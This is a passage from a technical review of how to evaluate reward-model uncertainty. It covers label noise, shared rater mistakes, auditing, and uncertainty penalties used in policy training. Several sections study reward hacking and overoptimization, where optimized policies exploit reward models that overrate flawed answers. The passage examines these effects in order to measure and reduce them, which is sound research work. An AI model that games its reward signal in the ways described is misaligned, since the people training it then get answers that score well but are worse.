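$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = (1-\alpha)(1-\beta)A+\alpha\beta(1-A)+\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\alpha(1-\beta)+(1-\alpha)\beta\big]$$

which simplifies to

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}}-0.5=(1-\alpha-\beta)(A-0.5)$$

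In the example, 356 judgments are labelled wrong, but 68 of them are actually right, so α is 0.19. Of the 644 labelled right, 32 are actually wrong, so β is 0.05. The distance from 0.5 is multiplied by 0.76, which reduces it from 0.12 to 0.09.

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove this rule for any classifier score, so the score with the highest AUROC on the noisy labels also has the highest on the correct ones. They show that balanced error, the average of the error rates on the two classes, has the same property, and give evidence that few other measures do.

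In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) derive the same rule for uncertainty scores. They call the noisy AUROC "unbiased" in the main text, but their derivation shows that it is biased towards 0.5. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) also concludes that random label errors bias the estimate. These errors preserve only the order of the AUROCs, and only on average. The gap between two AUROCs shrinks by the same factor, so detecting it at a factor of 0.76 takes about 1.7 times as many pairs.

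The order of the scores is reliable only when they are computed on the same judgments, because the factor α depends on the reward model's error rate. If a model misjudges 5% of pairs and 5% of the labels are wrong, half of its apparent errors are label mistakes, and α is 0.50.

| Reward model | Error rate | True AUROC | AUROC with 5% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
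| More accurate | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

The more accurate model has the better uncertainty score but a lower measured AUROC. As reward models improve, labels that were once good enough start to seriously distort the results.

### Mistakes shared with the reward model

Random labelling mistakes tend to make an uncertainty score look worse than it is, but labellers who are misled by the same answers as the reward model can make it look better. For example, if they mark 20 of the 40 wrong judgments in the most confident group as right and make no other mistakes, that group's measured error rate halves, although only 2% of all the labels are wrong. The last column below shows what happens if they instead overlook half of the model's errors in every group.

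| Metric | Correct labels | Half of the errors at 0.95 overlooked | Half of all errors overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| ECE | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Risk in the most confident group | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| AURC | 0.257 | 0.211 | 0.128 |

Every metric improves in the middle column, although the model is the same. The 20 overlooked judgments were the model's most confident mistakes, so they had counted heavily against the uncertainty score. Their low uncertainty now counts in its favor, which raises AUROC.

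The last column shows that shared mistakes don't always raise AUROC. If they are spread in proportion to the model's errors, many of the wrong judgments that get labelled correct have high uncertainty, and AUROC falls. Shared mistakes raise AUROC only if they are more common where the model is confident. That is plausible for reward models, because a polished style that convinces a rater can also produce a large margin.

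Santilli and colleagues found such an effect with answer length. They tested eight uncertainty methods on four language models and four question-answering datasets, using seven automatic ways of judging correctness. Several of these compared an answer's wording with a reference answer and tended to mark long answers wrong. With these labels, using an answer's length as its uncertainty score worked about as well as methods designed to measure uncertainty. When a language model judged correctness instead, length ranked last. The language model's labels also agreed better with human labels on 450 answers.

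In preference data too, labellers and reward models are likely to share a bias toward long answers. Wu found that a reward model still ordered answers by length after training on labels made uninformative by swapping half of them. A labeller who also prefers long answers would mark such a model's mistakes as correct.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) points out that GPT-4 determined some of the labels in RewardBench's difficult chat category, and that this favors reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. If GPT-4 chose the wrong label, such a model is likely to make the same mistake and be scored as correct.

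The usual signs of good labels don't reveal mistakes that raters share. Adding raters of the same kind makes the labels look more reliable without removing these mistakes, as in the first section's example of confident wrong answers.

### Mistakes on hard pairs

Labellers also make more mistakes when two answers are hard to compare. Even if these mistakes differ from the reward model's, they can make an uncertainty score look better than it is when the score is merely higher for hard pairs.

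Suppose a test set has 500 hard pairs and 500 easy ones, and the reward model misjudges 10% of each. An uncertainty score that is high on every hard pair and low on every easy one contains no information about the model's errors, so its true AUROC is 0.50. Now suppose a random 30% of the labels on hard pairs are wrong, and all the labels on easy pairs are correct. The apparent number of wrong judgments rises from 50 to 170 on hard pairs and stays at 50 on easy ones, which raises the measured AUROC to 0.67.

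In the 1,000-pair example, the effect is smaller. If 60 labels are wrong in the least confident group and 40 in the next, and the mistakes are random within each group, AUROC rises from 0.62 to 0.63. The same number of mistakes spread over all the pairs lowers it from 0.62 to 0.59.

Label mistakes can bias a comparison between margin and ensemble spread. A reward model trained on raters' choices often gives a small margin where raters split, and new labels from similar raters are least reliable on the same pairs. Margin's score then improves because margin predicts the raters' mistakes. Ensemble spread is meant to reflect missing training data, so its score may improve less, even if it is better at finding the model's own errors.

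### When neither answer is better

Some inconsistent labels reflect differences in taste rather than mistakes. If half of raters prefer a formal letter and half a friendly one, there may be no correct label for the pair, so a judgment about it can't be right or wrong. If raters must still choose, the ground truth becomes the preference of whichever rater labeled the pair.

Suppose 100 of the 200 pairs in the example's least confident group are such ties, and their labels are effectively random. Then about 50 of the group's 90 apparent errors are not real errors. Leaving out the ties lowers AUROC from 0.62 to 0.60, because part of the original score came from assigning low confidence to ties.

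For these pairs, it is better to check whether the preference probability matches the share of raters who chose each answer, as the section on calibration discusses. Thies and colleagues want a model's probabilities to distinguish consensus from contested preferences. They cite Halpern and colleagues, who train an ensemble of reward functions to match the distribution of annotators' preferences. If the labels include a "tie" option, the tester can also check that margins are close to zero on ties.

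The simplest solution is to drop ties, as Badshah and colleagues did before testing SCOPE. Every remaining pair then has a preferred answer, but the resulting risk guarantee doesn't cover ties, which will still occur when the judge is in use. A report should include the number of pairs dropped and the model's confidence on them.

To tell mistakes from disagreement, the tester can return a sample of pairs to the same raters after a delay, without showing their earlier choices. If raters often reverse their choices, the original labels were unreliable. If they each repeat their choices but still disagree with each other, the disagreement is probably real. For questions of fact, the tester can also give raters more time or evidence, which should bring them into agreement if mistakes caused the earlier split. But raters who agree after a second look may still share a mistake.

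### How often labels are wrong

Published figures on label errors vary widely, partly because they measure different things. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a program that flags labels likely to be wrong, on five preference datasets.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
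| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The two highest figures are not believable as rates of random mistakes. If 39% of HH-RLHF's labels were wrong at random, even a perfect reward model would agree with only 61% of held-out labels. Wu's smaller reward model stayed above 61% agreement on that dataset even after he swapped up to 30% of its training labels. The figures are probably high partly because the researchers score single answers rather than pairs. A rater may have picked a poor answer because the other was worse, and a program that sees only the poor answer could flag the correct label as wrong.

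*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical model of how test-takers answer questions to find suspicious labels in reward benchmarks. It lists 15 doubtful pairs in RewardBench's ordinary chat category, all from one source. RewardBench's makers built these pairs from the answers of two language models with very different win rates, and labelled the stronger model's answer as better. People checked the ranking but had no separate standard for judging the content. In one case, the prompt asked for a "brief description" and the answer labelled worse gave one, while the answer labelled better went on for paragraphs.

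*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports much better agreement. Three doctoral students in language processing each relabelled the same 50 RewardBench tasks, drawn from those that ten top reward models most often got wrong. Their majority vote matched the benchmark's label on 49 of the 50 tasks (98%), which gives a 95% interval of about 0.1% to 11% for the rate of disagreement. This sample would rarely include wrong labels that the reward models agree with, because those models are then scored as correct.

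*RewardBench 2* (2025) used GPT-4o to label answers to its factual questions, then asked a Claude model to pick the most accurate of the four answers to each question. It discarded about 30% of the items because the two models disagreed. Either model could have been right on those items, so 30% is not the labels' error rate. The filter probably removed many wrong labels, but it also removed difficult questions and kept any mistakes that both models made.

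### Collecting several labels per pair

If each pair has labels from more than one rater, the tester can estimate how often they err without knowing any correct answers. Suppose two raters err independently, each on a share η of pairs, and neither favors the answer shown first. They disagree when exactly one of them errs, so the rate of disagreement is d = 2η(1 − η), and

$$\eta=\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2d}}{2}$$

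A disagreement rate of 18% thus implies that each rater errs on 10% of pairs. With three raters, the tester no longer has to assume equal error rates. If $d_{12}$ is the rate at which raters 1 and 2 disagree, then

$$1-2\eta_1=\sqrt{\frac{(1-2d_{12})(1-2d_{13})}{1-2d_{23}}}$$

For example, disagreement rates of 14%, 23% and 26% imply that the first rater errs on 5% of pairs, the second on 10% and the third on 20%.

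*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) covers the more general case in which a rater can err more often in one direction, for instance by favoring whichever answer comes first. Hanada and Futami prove that three informative raters are enough to recover all the error rates. Two are enough if the tester can use the model's predictions to split the examples into groups with different shares of positive labels. Both results require the raters to err independently of one another given the true label, and to be equally reliable at every level of the model's confidence.

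Shared mistakes violate these assumptions. If two raters make the same mistake on 6% of pairs and each errs alone on another 4%, both have an error rate of 10%. They disagree on only 8% of pairs, so the formula gives an error rate of 4%.

Even when raters err independently, a majority vote helps much less on hard pairs. If three raters each err on 10% of easy pairs and 40% of hard pairs, the majority is wrong on 2.8% of easy pairs and 35% of hard ones. The remaining mistakes are therefore concentrated on hard pairs, where they can inflate AUROC.

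### Auditing a sample

An audit by more reliable judges avoids these assumptions, provided that the auditors are right. The overall rate of wrong labels isn't enough, because it doesn't show whether the mistakes help or hurt the reward model. The tester should draw random samples separately from each confidence group, and within each group from the judgments labelled right and those labelled wrong. If a group has R judgments labelled right and W labelled wrong, its true number of errors is

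$$(1-\alpha)\,W+\beta\,R$$

where α and β are now the shares of mistaken labels that the audit found in that group.

In the example of shared mistakes, the most confident group has 180 judgments labelled right and 20 labelled wrong. If auditors check 90 of the 180, they should find about 10 that are really wrong, which implies about 20 among all 180. Adding the 20 already labelled wrong gives 40 wrong out of 200, so the estimated risk rises from 0.10 to its true value of 0.20, with a standard error of about 0.02. The tester can recompute all the metrics after correcting the counts in every group.

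Checking only the judgments labelled wrong, because they are fewer and seem the obvious place to find mistakes, always favors the model. With 10% of labels wrong at random, this audit would correct the 68 right judgments labelled wrong in every 1,000, but miss the 32 wrong ones labelled right. The measured error rate would fall from 0.356 to 0.288, below the true rate of 0.32.

Extra votes can make an audit more efficient. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) estimates the rate of wrong labels in 50,000 images, each with one submitted label and two more from other people. It divides the images into 40 groups by the submitted label and whether the other two support it. It tracks the estimate with a confidence sequence, an interval that remains valid however often the auditors check the results, so they can stop once the interval is narrow enough. Auditors could group preference pairs by the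 model's confidence, the label and the number of votes that support the label.

### Correcting the metrics for a known error rate

If the mistakes are random and η is known, the tester can invert the earlier formulas. The true accuracy in a group is

$$a=\frac{a_{\text{observed}}-\eta}{1-2\eta}$$

In the most confident group, this correction turns 0.74 back into 0.80. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses such a correction to compute a calibration error from noisy labels, and notes that it requires only the average rate of mistakes in each bin, not a decision about every label.

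Hanada and Futami apply the correction to each label before averaging. With η = 0.1, a judgment labelled right counts as 1.125 and one labelled wrong as −0.125. Accuracy estimates from corrected labels are less precise than those from error-free labels, with standard errors of 0.039 and 0.028 respectively in the most confident group.

They also tested recalibrating a model on noisy labels. On an income-prediction dataset with simulated label mistakes, fitting to the average of the noisy labels raised the true ECE from 6.6% to 9.2%, while fitting to the corrected labels lowered it to 0.8%. A harder test used photographs labelled by real people, where the assumptions may fail. Fitting to the average vote lowered the ECE measured against the votes from 2.8% to 0.5%, but made calibration worse against the reference labels. The corrected version improved calibration against the reference labels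 but raised the ECE against the votes to 4.3%, so someone who had only the votes would have chosen the wrong version.

AUROC needs one more step, because α and β depend on the true error rate. *Differentially Private AUC Computation in Vertical Federated Learning* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2022) first recovers the true share of each class and then inverts the AUROC rule. In the example, the true error rate is (0.356 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.32, which gives α = 0.19 and β = 0.05, and the corrected AUROC is 0.5 + 0.091/0.76 = 0.62. Participants in that paper's setting flip labels on purpose to protect privacy, so the flip rate is known exactly and doesn't depend on the item being labeled. With preference labels, the flip rate usually has to be estimated and varies from item to item.

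Applying this correction to shared mistakes moves the scores further from their true values. Suppose an audit of the earlier example finds that 2% of labels are wrong, and the tester assumes the mistakes are random. The correction raises accuracy in the most confident group from 0.90 to 0.92, but the true value is 0.80. It also raises AUROC from 0.66 to 0.67, but the true value is 0.62.

### Bounds for an unknown error rate

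Without an audit, the tester can report how much the conclusion depends on η. If mistakes are random, measured risk is at least η in every group, apart from sampling noise, so the lowest measured risk is an upper limit on η. In the example with random mistakes, the most confident group has a measured risk of 0.26, so η is between 0 and 0.26. Menon and colleagues use a similar idea to estimate error rates from the range of the predicted probabilities.

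| Assumed share of wrong labels | Corrected AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | 0.62 |
| 0.15 | 0.64 |
| 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 0.26 | 0.77 |

If any of the labels could be wrong, the tester needs an upper limit on the number of mistakes to work out the worst case. Each wrong label changes ECE by at most 1/n, where n is the number of pairs, so the error in ECE is at most the share of labels that are wrong. In the example with shared mistakes, the measured ECE is 0.05, so if at most 2% of labels are wrong, the true ECE is between 0.03 and 0.07.

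AUROC and selective risk are more sensitive to label errors. With the same limit of 20 wrong labels, the true AUROC could be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.71, and the true risk in the most confident group could be as high as 0.20, compared with the measured 0.10. In this case, the true values are at the unfavorable end of all three ranges. With a limit of 5%, the AUROC range widens to about 0.56–0.76, which is too wide to compare most uncertainty scores.

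### A second source of truth

The best check for shared mistakes is a second set of labels whose mistakes have different causes. For programming tasks, the tester can run each program on test cases. The tests may miss a bug, but a confident explanation won't affect their results. If AUROC is 0.66 against raters' labels and 0.62 against test results on the same pairs, the tester should examine the pairs where the two sources disagree, starting with those where the model is most confident.

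Agreement between two sources of labels is useful evidence that a label is correct only if the sources would make mistakes on different pairs. Santilli and colleagues recommend using language models to judge correctness, but only after checking their judgments against people's. They also warn that using the same language model to judge correctness and to produce the uncertainty score could inflate the result. For the same reason, a reward model trained on one language model's preferences shouldn't be tested only on that language model's labels.

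Many requests, such as those for advice, have no test cases or answer key. Results from maths and programming may not carry over to them, because the mistakes that raters and reward models share may be different. For these requests, the tester can have experts check confident pairs, as described in the section on gold rewards, without showing them the model's scores or the existing labels.

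## Which metrics matter when a policy is optimized

The tests so far use a fixed set of answers. Optimizing a policy changes the answers it produces, so an uncertainty score that identified errors well in the original test set may miss the errors that matter after optimization. The right metric also depends on how the developer uses the score.

Routing sends uncertain pairs to a stronger judge, and filtering leaves them out of training. Both apply a threshold, so their results depend only on which pairs fall on each side of it. Squaring every uncertainty score doesn't change this split if the developer squares the threshold too. Selective risk at the planned coverage is therefore a more direct measure than AUROC.

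In active learning, people label the pairs expected to teach the model most. Choosing those pairs requires the epistemic part of the uncertainty, because more labels can't reduce the aleatoric part. If several reward models all give 0.52 on a pair because raters split evenly, another label teaches the models almost nothing. But the models' predictions won't match nearly half of the labels on such pairs, so an uncertainty score that ranks them first gets a higher AUROC for predicting errors.

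A high AUROC is therefore no reason to expect active learning to work. The direct test is to train one model on examples selected by the uncertainty score and another on the same number of randomly selected examples, then compare their error rates. Ensemble spread failed this test in Gleave and Irving's experiment. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tried selecting preference pairs by the judges' disagreement, but its pilot had only three training seeds, too few to establish whether this helped.

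### A penalty needs the right scale

In policy training, uncertainty is most commonly used as a penalty. The developer replaces the reward model's score r̂(y) for an answer y with r̂(y) − λu(y), where u is the uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because u is subtracted from the score, its size matters as well as how it ranks answers.

Suppose a prompt has three candidate answers and two available uncertainty scores, u₁ and u₂.

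| Answer | Model's score | True quality | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 4.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| C | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model's errors are 3.0, 0.5 and 0.2, so both uncertainty scores have a rank correlation of 1 with the size of the error. With u₁, any λ between 0.5 and 4 selects B, the best answer. With u₂, values below 1.2 select A and higher values select C, so no λ selects B. Tuning λ can correct uncertainty scores that are all wrong by the same factor, but not scores whose relative sizes are wrong.

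The method that Pan and colleagues propose for policy training contains a mistake of this kind. It modifies GRPO, an algorithm that draws a group of answers to each prompt and divides each reward's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. In their illustration, a padded answer receives a score of 20 and a good, short one receives 8. The group mean is 9, so training pushes the policy towards the padded answer (+1.66) and slightly away from the good one (−0.15). To prevent this, they shrink each answer's contribution according to its noise variance, which they estimate from the width of a 90% interval:

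$$\sigma_{\text{noise}}=\frac{\text{width}}{1.645}$$

A normal 90% interval is 2 × 1.645 standard deviations wide, so this formula doubles the standard deviation and quadruples the variance. The method then subtracts the average noise variance from the observed variance of the rewards to estimate how much the answers really differ. If the true differences and the noise both have a variance of 1, the observed variance is 2 and the method subtracts 4 instead of 1. It treats the negative result as almost zero, which removes nearly all of the learning signal. AUROC, rank correlation and the error on the least uncertain half of the answers would not reveal this mistake. The paper's abstract claims less reward hacking, but the paper tests only the reward model and leaves policy training to future work.

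The penalty in PURM, the probabilistic reward model of Sun and colleagues, has a different weakness because it measures uncertainty by how much reward distributions overlap. If all the distributions have a standard deviation of 1, two with the same mean overlap completely, and two whose means differ by 4 have an overlap of 0.14. A score far above all the others therefore makes an answer look certain. During training, the researchers compare each answer with up to 10,000 earlier samples, so the comparison group changes as the policy changes, but an outlier still gets a small penalty.

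Dividing a reward by its uncertainty also requires a meaningful zero. Banerjee and colleagues state that their best policy gives an answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(y)}{\beta\sigma^2(y)}\right)$$

where π₀ is the starting policy and σ² is the variance of the reward. Take two answers with scores of 1 and 2 and variances of 1 and 4. The ratios are 1 and 0.5, so the formula favors the first. Subtracting 3 from both scores changes no preference probability, but the ratios become −2 and −0.25, and the formula now favors the second. The derivation has dropped a constant. The exact solution contains r̂ − μ instead of r̂, where μ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the arbitrary offset then cancels.

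### A bound on what pessimism can lose

With a valid scale, a penalty comes with a guarantee. Let r(y) be the true quality of an answer and y* the best candidate. Suppose the model's error is at most λu(y) on every candidate, and the developer picks ŷ, the answer with the highest penalized score. Then

$$r(\hat y)\;\ge\;\hat r(\hat y)-\lambda u(\hat y)\;\ge\;\hat r(y^*)-\lambda u(y^*)\;\ge\;r(y^*)-2\lambda u(y^*)$$

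The first step holds because the model overrates ŷ by at most λu(ŷ), the second because ŷ has the highest penalized score, and the third because the model underrates y* by at most λu(y*). The developer therefore loses at most 2λu(y*) compared with the best choice. For u₁ and λ = 1, this limit is 2 and the actual loss is 0. For u₂, the limit is 5.8 and the actual loss is 1.5.

Without a penalty, similar steps show that the loss is at most λu(y*) + λu(ŷ), where ŷ is now the answer with the highest raw score. The λu(ŷ) term can be very large because a search may end at an answer about which the model has almost no information. The penalty removes this term from the guarantee.

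It therefore matters that the model doesn't overrate the *selected* answer by more than the stated bound, and that uncertainty is low on good answers. Uncertainty on bad answers can be far too high without doing harm. The argument extends to a trained policy if averages over its answers replace the single values. A policy that fully maximizes the average penalized reward is worse than any other policy by at most 2λ times that other policy's average uncertainty.

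The condition becomes harder to meet as the search includes more candidates. If the error is normally distributed and u is its correct standard deviation, covering all the candidates at once with 90% probability requires a λ of about 2.2 for 4 candidates, 3.3 for 100, and 4.4 for 10,000.

Some methods assume a condition like this one. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) assumes that the expected error is at most an increasing function of ensemble disagreement and the variance between annotators. This limits only the average error, and optimization tends to select answers with above-average errors. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking, but the experiments used gridworlds and simulated robot control with synthetic annotators, where the assumption may be easier to satisfy than with language models.

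### Why averages mislead

Suppose one answer in 100 has a flaw that makes the reward model score it far too high with low uncertainty. The probability that a sample of n answers includes at least one such answer is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 3.9% for n = 4 and 63% for n = 100.

The flaw would barely affect the metrics on an ordinary test set. The example's 1,000 pairs contain 2,000 answers, of which about 20 would be flawed. Even if the reward model wrongly preferred each of these to the other answer in its pair, with a confidence of 0.95, removing those 20 errors would only raise AUROC from 0.62 to 0.66 and lower the ECE from 0.07 to 0.05.

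The effect on best-of-n is much larger. Suppose flawed answers have a true quality of −3 but always get the highest score. The other answers have a true quality with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model adds an independent normal error with the same standard deviation. The table also gives the KL divergence from the starting policy, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | KL divergence | Chance of a flawed answer | Quality without flaws | Quality with flaws |
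|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 0 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 3.9% | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 10% | 1.09 | 0.70 |
| 32 | 2.50 | 28% | 1.46 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 63% | 1.77 | −1.25 |

With flaws, quality peaks at about n = 9 and then falls far below its starting level. Whether an uncertainty score would prevent this decline depends on whether it is high on the flawed answers, not on how well it ranks the other 99%.

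Selecting the highest-scoring answer makes intervals unreliable even when there are no flawed answers. In the same model, every answer's error has a standard deviation of exactly 1, so an uncertainty of 1 is correct everywhere. The reward model overrates about 2% of random answers by more than two standard deviations, but it overrates 7% of best-of-4 winners and 38% of best-of-100 winners by that much. Intervals that pass a test on random answers would therefore fail to contain the true reward for over a third of the answers users see with best-of-100 selection.

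### Recomputing the metrics on selected answers

When a policy is optimized, the tester should recompute every metric on the answers that optimization selects. For best-of-n, the tester can draw 256 answers to each prompt and record which one the reward model scores highest among the first 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. Only these winners and one random answer for comparison need trusted labels, so each prompt requires at most six labels. For reinforcement learning, the tester saves the policy at several distances from its starting point and draws new answers from each saved version.

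At each stage, the tester should report the signed gap, which is the winner's margin over the random answer minus the gold margin for the same two answers. A positive gap that grows with n means the search is finding overrated answers. The tester should also report the share of winners that the model overrates by more than λu, and the AUROC for wrong judgments among pairs of high-scoring answers. Reinforcement learning has no single winner, so the tester can instead report the signed gap in the highest-scoring tenth of each policy's answers.

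Comparisons between methods should match policies by KL divergence, not by training steps. A penalty often makes the policy change more slowly, so after the same number of steps, a penalized policy may look safer only because it has changed less.

### Overoptimization and ensembles

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) made this kind of measurement standard in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated a large reward model as the gold reward, trained smaller ones on its labels and tracked the gold reward as they optimized against the smaller models. For best-of-n, the gold reward followed a curve of the form

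$$d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants for each reward model. The curve rises, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls.

Ensembles were an early defence against overoptimization. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, rated answers by the lowest score in an ensemble or by the mean score minus a penalty for disagreement, and both methods reduced overoptimization. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pre-training runs, but that some bad answers still got high scores from every member.

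Afrin and Shihab explain this limit with a calculation. Suppose each of J members makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of two members have an average correlation of ρ. Then

$$\text{variance of the mean's error}=\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right),\qquad \text{average disagreement}=\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)$$

The error variance of the ensemble mean and the disagreement among members add up to σ², the error variance of a single member. With four members and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the mean's error variance is 62.5% of σ² and disagreement is the other 37.5%. If the correlation is 0.9, the shares are 92.5% and 7.5%. Among ensembles with equally good members, the one with the smallest average disagreement therefore has the largest error. Within one ensemble, disagreement can still help find errors if the members' errors are larger on some answers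 than on others.

No calculation on the members' scores can recover an error that all the members share. Suppose every member overrates polished answers by 2 points. The scores would be the same if polished answers were better by 2 points and the members were right. Only an outside measure of quality can distinguish the two cases.

Afrin and Shihab also bound how far the best-of-n winner is overrated on average, apart from any constant offset on the prompt. If v is the variance of the mean's error and the tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, the limit is

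$$\sqrt{2v\log n}$$

With v = 0.625, the formula gives 1.3 for n = 4 and 2.4 for n = 100. Rare, large errors violate the condition on the tails. If one answer in 100 is overrated by 10 points and the rest have no error, the variance is about 1 and the formula gives 3.0 for n = 100, but the largest error among the 100 answers averages 6.3.

The experiment with real models used five judges and maths problems from GSM8K. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and different rules combined the judges' scores to choose one. On 120 test problems, the plain average chose a correct solution 10.0% of the time, the best single judge 7.5% and the average with an uncertainty penalty 10.8%. The penalty's advantage over the plain average was one problem. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct solution among the 32, so every rule chose a wrong solution for most of the problems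 that had a correct one. Averaged over all possible panels, five judges beat single judges by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). These results support averaging the judges' scores but can't establish whether using their disagreement helps too.

The choice of outside measure also affected the results. The rank correlation between two held-out judges was 0.42 on GSM8K but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where developers most need a reward model. A gold-reward gap on such prompts could change completely with a different gold model.

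### Penalties in reinforcement learning

Sun and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, against five kinds of reward model. They watched for when their gold model's scores began to fall. In the table, accuracy is the average of the four RewardBench categories, which the researchers tested separately.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Start of reward hacking |
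|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley–Terry | 78.2% | About step 1,500 |
| Several heads on one network | 77.1% | About step 1,500 |
| Trained on augmented data | 79.1% | Slightly later |
| Ensemble of five | 80.3% | Slightly later |
| PURM with penalty | 79.8% | About step 3,000 |

PURM also reached the highest gold reward, which slower movement alone would not explain. But the two models that failed first were also the least accurate, so accuracy, rather than uncertainty, may explain some of the differences. It does not explain PURM's lead over the ensemble of five. Comparing PURM's own scores with and without the penalty would isolate the penalty's effect. A further control would shuffle the uncertainty values among answers to the same prompt, which keeps the size of the penalty but destroys its information.

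To measure risk across many runs, Banerjee and colleagues used their ten-headed ensemble to train 80 copies of GPT-2 with ordinary PPO and 80 with a variance-aware version, which holds the policy closer to its starting point on answers with high reward variance. Average gold reward did not differ significantly (0.31 for ordinary PPO and 0.34 for the variance-aware version). But 29% of the ordinary runs ended with a lower gold reward than the starting policy, compared with 5% of the variance-aware runs.

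Some of this gain may come from staying closer to the starting policy in general. The ordinary version weights the pull towards the starting policy by 1 on every answer, while the new version weights it by the reward variance. If that variance is usually above 1, the whole policy moves less. A control with a constant weight equal to the average variance would separate this effect from the effect of varying the weight between answers.

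In the study's other six settings, a language model gave each answer an interval. The researchers drew the training reward at random from the interval and took its midpoint as the true reward, so the uncertainty was correct by construction. The risk of ending below the starting policy fell in every setting, from 36% to 7% at best and from 48% to 41% at worst. These runs show how much correct uncertainty helps, but they don't test whether real reward models estimate uncertainty correctly. The benefit shrank when uncertainty varied less between answers. Results varied 4.5 times as much under ordinary PPO as under the new method with ratings from 1 to 100, but only 1.8 times as much with ratings from 1 to 10.

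### Can caution make reward hacking worse?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a stronger pull towards a reference policy during training can increase the damage from later optimization against reward models. They trained a 14-billion-parameter policy on preference data with three strengths of pull, then optimized each version against an ensemble of three reward models and tracked its accuracy on GSM8K. To measure damage, they divided reward and accuracy by their starting values and added up the gap wherever reward exceeded accuracy. The total rose from 31 to 43 to 146 as the pull became stronger.

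This is weak evidence. Three results in random order would form a perfect upward trend one time in six. In the run with the weakest pull, the gap fell to about −3 million. The formula adds only about 10⁻⁷ to the starting accuracy before dividing, so a run whose measured accuracy went from zero to 36% would produce a number of that size. The damage measure ignores negative gaps and would give such a run no credit for its improvement. (The paper describes the negative gap as a sign that the reward overstates true performance, but by its own definition the opposite holds.)

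The study also varied the pull towards a reference policy rather than a penalty on uncertainty, so it doesn't contradict the pessimism bound. As the pull became stronger, answers moved closer to the reward models' training data, but ensemble spread rose from 1.80 to 2.09. If that pattern is real, distance from the training data and ensemble spread are not interchangeable as uncertainty scores.

### Routing during training

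*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* sends some pairs to a stronger judge, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It compares selecting them by the reward model's uncertainty with selecting them at random, both on fixed pairs and in policy training.

| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Arena-Hard win rate of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No routing | 87.3% | 68.0% | 28.1% |
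| Random routing | 89.1% | 77.1% | 28.5% |
| Routing by uncertainty | 91.6% | 81.9% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 on every pair | 92.3% | 88.1% | – |

DeepSeek-R1 judged 42.5% of the pairs on RewardBench, 44.1% on RM-Bench and about 18% in policy training. On RewardBench, routing by uncertainty achieved 86% of the gain from sending every pair to the stronger judge. Uncertain pairs took longer to judge, but routing by uncertainty still did better than random routing in the same amount of time, reaching 90.6% after about 540 seconds compared with 89.1%.

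The effect on the trained policy is much less certain. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so a 95% interval for a win rate near 29% is roughly ±4 points, and the paper gives no intervals for its main results. Routing about 6% of pairs at random gave a win rate of 26.5%, below the 28.1% without routing. On MT-Bench, another test of instruction following, routing about 18% of calls by uncertainty scored 7.71, compared with 7.45 for random routing. At about 6% of calls, routing by uncertainty scored slightly lower than random routing, 7.65 against 7.71.

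Random variation between training runs could explain why occasional help from a better judge seemed to hurt. Another possible cause is a mismatch in scale between the two judges. The method turns each of the better judge's verdicts into a margin that represents near-certainty. If the assumed probability were 99%, the margin would be 4.6, which may be much larger than the reward model's own margins. If so, a few randomly chosen pairs would dominate the update. Deciding which pairs to route only requires ranking them, but training on the combined judgments requires both judges' margins to be on the same scale.

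### Do better metrics predict better policies?

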